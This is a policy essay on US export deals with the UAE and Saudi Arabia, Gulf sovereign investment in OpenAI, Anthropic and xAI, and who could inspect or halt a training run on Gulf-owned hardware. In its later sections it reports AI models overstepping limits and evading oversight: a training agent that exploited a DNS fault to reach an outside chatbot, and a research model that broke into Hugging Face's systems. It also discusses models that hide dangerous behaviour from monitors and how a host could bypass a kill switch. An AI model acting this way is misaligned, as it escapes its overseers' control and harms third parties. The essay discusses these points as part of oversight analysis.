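Waiting eventually produced a security offer. In February 2026, G42 announced a system for tracking chips and checking users. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. The system was voluntary, though, and part of it was still only planned. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls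 Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that after talks in March, the State Department described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" a shared monitoring display. The department also tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance".

### The July 2026 easing

Less than four months later, BIS let G42 and the Emirati government buy advanced chips without a licence. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for this change for years, and no other Middle Eastern state had the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The UAE also left the country category its officials had criticized to the American visitors.

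The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes an increasingly important Emirati role in Washington's Iran strategy. If the official explanation is right, the UAE's bargaining power came from its military and diplomatic help. Stargate UAE was not running, so control of the cluster can't have been the source.

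Just Security found it unclear what the United States had received, since the UAE had offered nothing visible on its relations with China or Russia.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it cited the military partnership and the renewed promise of matching investment. It also said it expected easier trade to equip the UAE to support American interests in the region.

These benefits are real, but most were not new. The UAE had promised the investment in 2025 and had already helped in the war. Rewarding a partner for past help may encourage it to help again but doesn't oblige it to. The administration kept some leverage by making G42's exemption expire in April 2027. The Emirati government's own exemption has no expiry date, so TNW's remark that each concession has won a permission with an expiry date is true of G42 but not of the government.

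Congressional Democrats suspect that private money mattered more than the war. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* lists an Emirati purchase of 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company alongside ten American decisions that benefited the UAE, all made before the July rule. The timing raises a fair question but doesn't show what caused the decisions. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced it. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, House Democrats asked what criteria the Commerce Department had used. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has testified that he did not discuss the restrictions with the cryptocurrency company or the president's family.

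All three episodes concern access to chips that the Gulf did not yet have. They show that Washington could get concessions before delivery and that the UAE could win better terms by being useful in other ways. None tested Vernon's main claim, about what a host does once the valuable equipment is on its soil.

### A safety problem on host-owned machines

Suppose an American developer is training a model on a cluster that a Gulf state company owns. The developer's tests show that the model can hide dangerous behaviour from its monitors, and an earlier version, already serving the public, probably has the same fault. The developer wants to stop both the training run and the service, but the state company wants the service to continue because government offices depend on it. This is a realistic worry in Abu Dhabi, where, according to CSIS, a platform built with G42, Microsoft and OpenAI handles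 health care, licence renewals and car registrations.

If the developer's staff operate the cluster, they decide what happens in the first few minutes. They can halt the run, stop the model from answering users, and delete or lock its weights. The host can't force them to restart the service by cutting the power or closing the building, since either would also stop it. The developer could offer an older model without the fault, or serve the offices from another country if local law allows it.

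The host would be in a much stronger position if it had a usable copy of the weights and engineers who could run them, because it could keep the service going after the developer withdrew. Having the storage drives would not be enough if the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere, so controlling the keys would matter more than owning the chips.

Over the following weeks, the dispute would depend on money. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of US costs, $8.5 billion a year, a 1 GW cluster costs about $700 million a month whether or not it does useful work, and a 200 MW cluster costs about $140 million. A developer that still had to pay rent would be under strong pressure to restart, especially if the host's sovereign wealth fund was also an investor in the company. A right to suspend payments during a safety shutdown would reduce that pressure. Microsoft (2024) describes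 a binding agreement with G42 that covers responsible use of AI, but its text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such a right.

Washington could back the developer by threatening to withhold the next shipment of chips, but that would affect the host's plans for next year more than its decision today. A call between leaders might work faster, but it might also end with Washington siding with the host, if the host had recently helped in a war and the administration wanted to keep it friendly.

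The situation would be more dangerous if the developer and the host both wanted to continue a run. Either could stop it quickly, but neither would. Of the three, only the US government might then object, and its ways of pressuring the host are the slowest. It would have to rely on whatever authority it has over the American developer, and it would first have to learn about the problem.

### What would show that leverage lasts

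The next test of US leverage is G42's April 2027 deadline, when BIS will have to decide whether to renew the company's exemption. G42 will probably have many more chips by then. If officials get firm security terms, such as regular inspections and a finished monitoring system, they will have kept their leverage through at least one large delivery. Renewal in return for another investment pledge would suggest that they can still obtain money but not oversight. Just Security's analysts also think the July easing could be vulnerable under new leaders in Washington.

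Chinese chip supply will matter as much as American policy. A few thousand Huawei chips in a Gulf data centre would mean little, but a site of several hundred megawatts running popular models on Chinese hardware would show that Washington's main source of pressure was weakening. A long slowdown in chip improvement would be another sign, since a host could then keep its old machines without falling far behind.

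Developers could test their leverage by regularly moving a Gulf site's work to other countries for a few days. If customers hardly noticed, the developers' threat to leave would be credible. War on the Rocks warns that American leverage in the Gulf is fragile without resilience and enforceable compliance, and these exercises would measure the resilience.

The strongest evidence would be a Gulf company accepting an unwelcome demand when its main cluster was already full of new chips and it had no large order waiting for approval. The demand might be to remove a profitable customer or shut down a service for safety reasons.

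## What sovereign wealth money buys from AI developers and governments

A Gulf government can also gain influence over an AI developer by owning part of it. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, the future tenant of Stargate UAE, and in its rivals Anthropic and xAI. State investors from Qatar and Saudi Arabia have bought shares in some of the same companies. Their stakes are too small to decide a vote, but a developer may still hesitate to upset an investor whose money it will want again, or one that also supplies its data centre.

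### Who has invested in what

The first large Gulf holding in a frontier developer came from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In March 2024, the FTX estate sold most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, and the bulk went to Mubadala. MGX began backing OpenAI in October 2024, according to Phenomenal World. The table lists the publicly known purchases up to early December 2026.

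| Date | Developer | Gulf investor | Its contribution | Whole deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Mubadala | Most of the total | $884 million sale of FTX's shares |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | MGX | Not disclosed | $6.6 billion |
| December 2024 | xAI | MGX | Not disclosed | $6 billion |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | MGX | Not disclosed | $40 billion, at a $300 billion valuation |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Not disclosed | $13 billion |
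| October 2025 | OpenAI | MGX | Not disclosed | $6.6 billion sale of existing shares, at $500 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | MGX and QIA | Not disclosed | $20 billion |
| By February 2026 | xAI | Humain | $3 billion | Made before xAI merged with SpaceX |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MGX (co-lead) and QIA | Not disclosed | $30 billion, at $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | MGX (co-lead) | At most about $9 billion | $122 billion, at $852 billion |
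| May 2026 | Anthropic | MGX and QIA | Not disclosed | $65 billion, at $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | MGX | Not disclosed | Stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Emirati group including MGX | Reportedly billions of dollars | Up to $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion |

The table is probably incomplete. Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, counts the March 2026 purchase as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which implies six in all by then, but the table has only four. Zawya dates the three Qatari purchases of Anthropic shares but gives no amounts. The announcements mention no board seat or special right for a Gulf fund, but MGX co-led two of the rounds, and lead investors usually help negotiate the terms.

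MGX invested at most $9 billion in OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the total, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Another $3 billion came from individuals, as MENA Startup Digest's *UAE’s MGX Joins OpenAI in Historic $122 Billion Funding Round* reports. MGX shared the remaining $9 billion with about two dozen other investors, so it bought at most 1 per cent of OpenAI in that round, and probably much less.

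Some Gulf money may also reach developers indirectly. Sanabil, a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has backed American venture firms including Coatue and Insight Partners. Anthropic lists both among the investors in its May 2026 round. Whether any Saudi money was in the funds that bought the shares isn't public.

### Why votes matter little

MGX hasn't said how many Anthropic shares it owns, but it did tell Bloomberg that its paper gain was about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. That is enough for an estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 per cent of the company, so:

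Total shares ≈ 1.94 billion ÷ 0.146 ≈ 13.3 billion

Value at $97.17 a share ≈ $1.29 trillion

(The usual headline valuation of $1.5 trillion, at a lower share price, probably includes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued.)

The gain is what MGX's shares are worth minus what it paid for them. If it paid half the closing price on average, its stake is worth $40 billion, or 3.1 per cent of the company. If it paid a quarter of the closing price, the stake is worth about $27 billion, or 2.1 per cent.

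MGX's share of the votes is smaller still. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, a company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Ordinary Class A shares carry the rest, so their holders could not outvote the founders even together. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. If all of MGX's shares are Class A, it has roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of the votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board.

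OpenAI is similar in this respect, because its non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. The stakes in xAI became small holdings in SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

An investor can matter a great deal without voting, as Amazon and Google do at Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them on computing, whether or not it uses all of it. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warns shareholders that these companies are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee.

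### The company that needs another round

A developer that expects to ask an investor for more money has a reason to keep that investor happy, whatever rights the investor's shares carry. The reason is stronger when the money would be harder to get elsewhere. By this measure, OpenAI has more reason to keep Abu Dhabi happy now than it did in the spring.

In September 2026, OpenAI hoped to raise up to $30 billion. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, unusually, set its own valuation of about $1.4 trillion and had no lead investor to negotiate it. MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might provide up to $10 billion. By 6 November, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target by at least a third and its valuation to $1.25 trillion. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reports that the Emirati group was expected to be the largest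 investor. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing only hundreds of millions of dollars.

Investors have paid in $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), but its sources didn't name them. Up to $9 billion more could follow, bringing the round to $20 billion. If the Emirati funds provide the $10 billion they discussed in October, they will own another 0.8 per cent of OpenAI but will have supplied half of that total. All the Gulf investors together can't have supplied more than about 7 per cent of the March round.

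OpenAI would probably survive without Gulf sovereign wealth funds. It had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of September and plans to list its shares in 2027. But it also has more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres, and a failed funding round just before the listing would frighten other investors. Abu Dhabi's leverage over OpenAI is therefore likely to be greatest between now and the listing, after which OpenAI could sell shares to anyone.

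Phenomenal World cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sought $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026, and they have provided much less. This suggests the funds are careful about price, but it also leaves OpenAI a reason to keep asking.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before its listing brought in more. It has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so it may need large sums again, but it can now raise them on the stock market. MGX could sell its shares in protest. That would lower the share price for a while, but Anthropic would lose no cash.

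### Shares, rent and government contracts together

When the same people buy a developer's shares, build its data centre and sign its government contracts, a dispute over one can affect the others. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun is ultimately responsible for many of these decisions. MGX's first fund holds both OpenAI and Khazna, the developer of Stargate UAE, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. A higher rent for OpenAI would help one of the fund's investments at the expense of another, and OpenAI would find it awkward to resist the increase while asking the fund for money.

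OpenAI was combining several of these relationships in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports a series of agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investment institutions and energy companies, including some on the use of AI in public services. Regional funds were reportedly discussing the new financing round at about the same time. The published summary gives neither prices nor conditions, so it isn't clear whether any agreement depended on another. Abu Dhabi may simply have wanted both OpenAI's products and its shares because it thinks the company will do well.

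Saudi Arabia's dealings with xAI followed a similar sequence. Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500 MW Saudi data centre in November 2025, and within about three months Humain had invested $3 billion in xAI. The order of events is consistent with a package deal, but each part could also have made sense on its own.

The bundle gives a Gulf government more ways to reward a developer than to punish it. Cancelling OpenAI's government contracts would disrupt Emirati public services, and evicting it from Stargate UAE would leave G42 with an expensive, half-empty data center. Promising a developer its next contract does the government much less harm, and the government doesn't have to say what it wants in return.

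In the October 2025 share sale, by contrast, MGX and others bought shares from OpenAI's employees and early investors, and none of the money went to the company (Wamda, *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale*, 2025). The sale couldn't make OpenAI dependent on MGX for its running costs, but it let staff turn shares into cash, and they may hope for another sale. MGX said afterwards that it was pleased to be "a core partner to OpenAI", according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI*.

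### Dario Amodei's memo

In a Slack message that WIRED obtained in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, though he accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts this with his earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

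Amodei reasoned that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of it. He would have preferred that no developer take the money, but thought Anthropic couldn't keep refusing it once its rivals had accepted. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because control of the hardware could give an authoritarian government military power or leverage over democracies, whereas a shareholder without special rights would mainly get richer.

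He expected the leverage to come from later rounds, because the prospect of more money gives an investor some soft power. He worried that the largest sums would go only to companies that also agreed to other conditions. He therefore proposed seeking "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", as quoted in The American Bazaar. He would find out how much the funds would offer on those terms and refuse if they asked for anything beyond that.

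The plan was sensible, but it relied on Anthropic being able to refuse conditions when refusing would be hardest. A company that has already ordered the chips may find reasons to accept a condition it could easily turn down if it had cash in the bank.

Anthropic then did what the memo had proposed. The Qatar Investment Authority joined its $13 billion round two months later, and MGX co-led the $30 billion round the following February. By May 2026 Anthropic had listed MGX among the significant investors in its $65 billion round. The Qatari fund also took part but was not listed, so its contribution was probably smaller. Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money, and no Saudi state fund appears as a direct investor in the rounds listed above.

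No public evidence shows that Anthropic gave the funds anything except shares. Both funds invested after the memo became public, so its language didn't deter them. This is modest evidence that a developer doesn't have to flatter Gulf rulers to get their money. But Amodei hadn't meant the memo to be public, and executives who have seen a memo leak may write more carefully afterward.

Other developers have been less open about the trade-off. Altman has called Sheikh Tahnoun a "dear personal friend". In May 2025 OpenAI presented its OpenAI for Countries programme as a way to spread "democratic AI". It made Stargate UAE the programme's first project, although the UAE is not a democracy. OpenAI declined to comment on the October 2026 funding talks. A company that describes its hosts this way would find it harder to criticise them later, though Altman's warmth does not prove that he has changed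 a decision to please an investor.

Self-censorship of this kind leaves little evidence because people just don't write the paper or raise the objection. For example, an employee might leave a Gulf government's use of AI out of a report on misuse without any investor asking for it, and the employee's manager might not know.

### Are the funds investing for profit or for politics?

If oil states spend money abroad partly to buy protection, as Beblawi suggests in his account of Gulf aid, their AI investments should respond to political needs as well as expected returns. So far, the pursuit of profit alone would explain most of these investments. MGX bought into three competing developers in the same rounds as ordinary American investors, and has made about $20 billion on one of them.

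Research gives some reason to expect politics to affect how sovereign funds invest. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 private equity investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. They also tended to buy into industries where share prices were high relative to earnings, and those valuations tended to fall the following year. Funds with outside managers bought into cheaper industries, where valuations tended to rise.

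MGX would count as politically led because the national security adviser chairs its board. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, that board reviews and endorses its large investments, including the OpenAI purchase of early 2025. MGX has also put money into Khazna at home and into one of the most expensive industries abroad, which fits the study's pattern. Its gain on Anthropic so far doesn't fit. The study examined where funds invest and how well they do, so it can't show whether they influence the companies they buy. Nor does it prove that the politicians caused the poor results, because governments that put politicians in charge of a fund may differ in other ways from those that don't.

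MGX also no longer invests only Emirati state money. Its first fund closed in 2026 with $49 billion from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Europe and Asia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) puts its target at more than $100 billion in total assets. Outside investors will want returns, which should discourage MGX from sacrificing a profitable stake to make a political point.

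General measures of a fund's openness would not show whether it had asked an AI developer for a favour. The research company Global SWF, for example, scores state investors with 25 yes-or-no questions about governance, sustainability and resilience. A fund can do well by publishing its accounts, its mandate and the names of its directors.

### Money that reaches the president's family

Gulf money may also influence the officials who regulate AI. The clearest case for concern is World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Representatives of Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 per cent of the company for $500 million shortly before the inauguration in January 2025, according to Phenomenal World. MGX then bought a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, World Liberty's digital currency.

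USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. To create $2 billion of tokens, the issuer takes in $2 billion of ordinary money and holds it in reserve, and it can usually keep the interest for as long as people hold the tokens. At 4 per cent, the interest would be $80 million a year. Phenomenal World describes the $2 billion as capital committed to the Trump and Witkoff firm itself, but *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* explains more clearly that MGX was buying part of Binance. World Liberty gained the business of issuing the tokens, which was a large boost to a new currency but worth far less than $2 billion.

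Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July 2026 export rule, which favoured both G42 and MGX, a "corrupt deal". Citing the president's financial disclosure, she said Trump had made $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake. She asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify. The Commerce Department had attributed the rule to the UAE's military partnership, and Kessler has denied discussing the restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family.

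The share purchase, the stablecoin payment and the export rule are documented. The claim that the payments caused the rule is an inference from the order of events and from who benefited. The suspicion is reasonable, because a president whose family earns money from a foreign official has a conflict of interest even if he never acts on it. But the US government had other reasons to favour the UAE, and eight American technology companies also gained from the rule.

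Saudi Arabia also promised to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States, but its companies still need licences for chips. That contrast is consistent with the view that private payments won the UAE its exemption. It is equally consistent with the official explanation, since the Commerce Department singled out Emirati help in the war. Internal records showing who first proposed the exemption, and when, would be better evidence than the timing of the payments.

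### What US investment review covers

The main American check on foreign shareholders is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies. It can examine any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also examine smaller stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology or data. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it.

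Most notifications to CFIUS are voluntary, but an investor generally has to file if the American company makes technology that would need an export licence to reach that investor. A fund at least 49 per cent owned by a foreign government must also file if it takes 25 per cent or more of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. A purely financial stake of 2 or 3 per cent, with no access or special rights, falls outside these rules, which helps to explain why both sides might prefer such stakes.

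The UAE's new export status loosened the filing rules slightly. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains that some investments no longer need a compulsory filing because their technology now qualifies for certain export licence exceptions. One of those exceptions is open only to recipients that BIS has listed. MGX is not listed, so it probably benefits less than it would if it were. In November, BIS abolished its export category for model weights, which may have removed another reason for a compulsory filing, though developers also handle other controlled technology.

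CFIUS is designed to find investors who could take control of a company or learn its secrets. It would have little reason to object to an investor who asked for neither, even if the company expected that investor to supply half of its next funding round. It also does not usually review a developer's rental agreement in Abu Dhabi, which is not an investment in an American business.

### What would show influence on a developer's decisions

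Better disclosure would help show how much each fund owns. A company that lists its shares in the United States only has to name holders of more than 5 per cent, so OpenAI's prospectus may not mention MGX. Large investors in American shares also have to report their holdings every quarter, as the Public Investment Fund does. If MGX or its parent files such a report, its Anthropic stake could be disclosed in February 2027. Side agreements on information, future contracts or the location of data centres would reveal more than the number of shares, but a fund has no general duty to publish them.

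Changes in behaviour would be stronger evidence. Suppose a developer publicly supported strict chip controls for the Gulf, stopped discussing them while raising money from MGX, and resumed after the round closed. If this happened over several rounds, it would be hard to explain except as an effect of the funding. Researchers could check for this pattern in lobbying records and public comments on export rules. The comment period on the November 2026 rule gives developers an early chance to state a view.

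MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI is now raising money from Emirati funds and will depend on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, while Anthropic has plenty of cash. If the funds' influence comes from a company's need for money, OpenAI should be more accommodating than Anthropic until it lists its shares, and should become less accommodating afterwards. That change within OpenAI would be more informative than comparing what the two companies say about the Gulf today, which other differences between them could explain.

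The most direct test would be for a developer to act against a Gulf government's wishes a few weeks before asking that government's funds for money. It might, for example, withdraw a model from Emirati government offices for safety reasons, or publish evidence that a Gulf agency had misused it. If the funds still invested on the usual terms, Amodei's distinction between financial investment and influence would look sound. If they pulled out, other developers would learn that the funds had expected deference in return for investment.

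## Who could inspect or stop a training run, and what the public would learn

If a developer hesitated to stop a dangerous training run because it needed its host's money, someone else would need to know about the run and have the authority to end it. No law now in force clearly gives anyone outside the UAE that authority over a run in Abu Dhabi. California and the European Union can demand information from the developer wherever its chips are. The Emirati government can stop a run by cutting the power.

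Suppose that OpenAI went beyond the announced plans for Stargate UAE and trained a frontier model there, on chips that G42 probably owns.

### Laws that follow the developer

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to. The definition in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends on the amount of computing and not on where the chips are, so it would probably cover OpenAI, a San Francisco company, in Abu Dhabi too. The first phase of Stargate UAE could reach the threshold quickly. If its 253,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the time would be:

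10²⁶ ÷ (253,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1 million seconds ≈ 12 days

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, so a run could start and finish between two summaries. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

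The definition of an incident is narrow. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts if it happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so OpenAI might not have to report that someone had copied its model in Abu Dhabi.

SB 53 gives nobody the right to enter a data centre or halt a training run. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out both requirements. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about the cost of running a 1 GW cluster for an hour.

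The public might not hear of an incident either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. Foreign governments aren't on that list, so the Emirati authorities might not learn from California about an accident in their own country.

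Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on where a company offers its model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will. The first phase could pass that mark in little more than a day, so the Commission is more likely than California to hear about a run before it ends. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through a software connection or source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that developers who refuse face fines.

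Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request safety measures, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, if an evaluation raises serious concern. The Commission could use these powers to keep a model trained in Abu Dhabi out of Europe, and the prospect of losing that market might persuade OpenAI to stop a training run. But the powers don't let the Commission enter a building in the UAE, and a model built only for Emirati ministries would mostly fall outside them.

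### OpenAI's own procedures

OpenAI could act much faster than any regulator. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the stop works in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a particular program. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

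That design could suit a foreign site. If OpenAI connected a Gulf cluster to Control Room and the host cut the link, the models should stop. To keep them running, the host would need its own copy of the weights and software that bypassed the check. But the system handles inference, including the trial-and-error stage of training in which a model attempts tasks. It isn't clear whether it also covers pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text.

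In practice, deciding to stop a training run can take longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then voluntarily suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, at some cost, which is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without an order.

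OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the wider system, in which an internal safety group may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. After an earlier breach in July, when a research model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote their own reports. OpenAI gave them access, which a regulator with legal powers could have obtained without the company's permission.

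Public disclosure also depends on the company. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and its internal safety group settles disagreements. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an early use of the company's new reporting process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It calls a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star". None of this would bind G42 if G42 trained a model itself.

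### Host law and data embassies

The Emirati government could shut down a computing cluster without an AI law because it controls the police and the electricity supply. It has published AI principles, including a charter in 2024, but no public statute appears to give an Emirati safety regulator the job of inspecting training runs.

Saudi Arabia has considered letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centres. Its technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, for comment until 14 May. DGA Group (2025) describes three arrangements:

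- **Private Hub.** A foreign government runs the site alone.
- **Extended Hub.** An authorised company runs it under the foreign government's laws, for itself or for others.
- **Virtual Hub.** A Saudi provider runs it, but the customer's home country has jurisdiction over the customer's data.

Lawyers call these hubs "data embassies". According to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, a court in the customer's country could order data in a Virtual Hub to be disclosed or preserved. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, but could still intervene if this threatened the kingdom's "vital interests". Private Hubs would have privileges similar to an embassy's, which could keep Saudi inspectors out.

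An American developer in such a hub would operate under American law, which gives the federal government no general power to inspect or halt training. An order to hand over records would help investigators afterwards but wouldn't stop a run. The exception for vital interests also leaves Riyadh with the final say in the disputes that matter most to it.

The draft may never become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reported in 2026 that the government had not enacted it. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that the draft left the choice of regulator to the cabinet. Saudi authorities have meanwhile issued a Responsible AI Policy, a national risk framework and draft cybersecurity guidelines, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). Such policies do not necessarily give inspectors any powers. CMS describes an older guideline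 on generative AI, for example, as non-binding.

| Authority | Enter the site | Demand records | Order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | No | Risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| European Commission | No | Yes, for models offered in the EU | Can take a model off the EU market |
| OpenAI | Yes, as operator, unless the host closes the building | Holds its own | Yes, within 35 seconds of a decision for research inference |
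| US export officials | Unknown, because licence terms are secret | Some reporting required | No direct power; can refuse more chips |
| Emirati government | Yes, in practice | Probably | Yes, by order or by cutting the power |
| Saudi draft hub law (not enacted) | Embassy-style immunities may keep Saudi officials out of Private Hubs | Foreign courts could order disclosure | Saudi authorities could intervene for vital interests |

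### Sending evaluators abroad

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation to fill some of these gaps. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. It would also limit the speed of development and let the government block risky training. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees.

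Much of the oversight of a training run in Abu Dhabi could be done remotely. An evaluator in San Francisco could read the training code, test interim versions of the model and see the same alerts as OpenAI's staff. Checking that the machines were running only what the records showed would be harder. It might require someone to inspect the chips and network on site, with a visa and permission to enter. The UAE has withheld cooperation before, when its ambassador stopped congressional staff from meeting G42 in 2024.

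A US power to block training would work best against American developers. The US government could order OpenAI's managers to stop a run, and they could relay the order to Abu Dhabi within minutes. G42, an Emirati company, would not have to obey such an order if it trained its own model, unless the US government had made compliance a condition of buying chips. The law would have to cover American developers wherever they train, because a law limited to runs on American soil would give them a reason to move their riskiest work abroad.

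TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a leaked Anthropic draft that would reserve blocking for models threatening more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Without good access to the model, officials could rarely establish during a run that it posed a threat on that scale, so the blocking power would depend heavily on the evaluators.

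Congress may not pass any of this soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats who take control in January to be more receptive than the Republicans, but the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### What the public knows about the Gulf projects

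Rentier theory can be tested against the public record on these projects. If the theory is right, citizens will seldom demand information about a cluster, and local journalists will rarely be the first to report a problem with one.

| Subject | What is public | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Security terms | Approvals for up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, but not the conditions | US Commerce Department |
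| Size and progress | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE built but not yet running | Company statements; satellite images |
| Electricity | Planned capacity and general tariffs, but not what the AI tenants pay | Companies; an Abu Dhabi distributor |
| Water | No figure in the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus | None |
| Contracts | Partners and their roles, but not fees or who may order a shutdown | Companies |
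| Customers | Some names, but not the American customer for 50 MW of Humain's capacity | Companies |
| Worker safety | More than 5,000 workers on site in December 2025; no injury record appears to be public | The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper |
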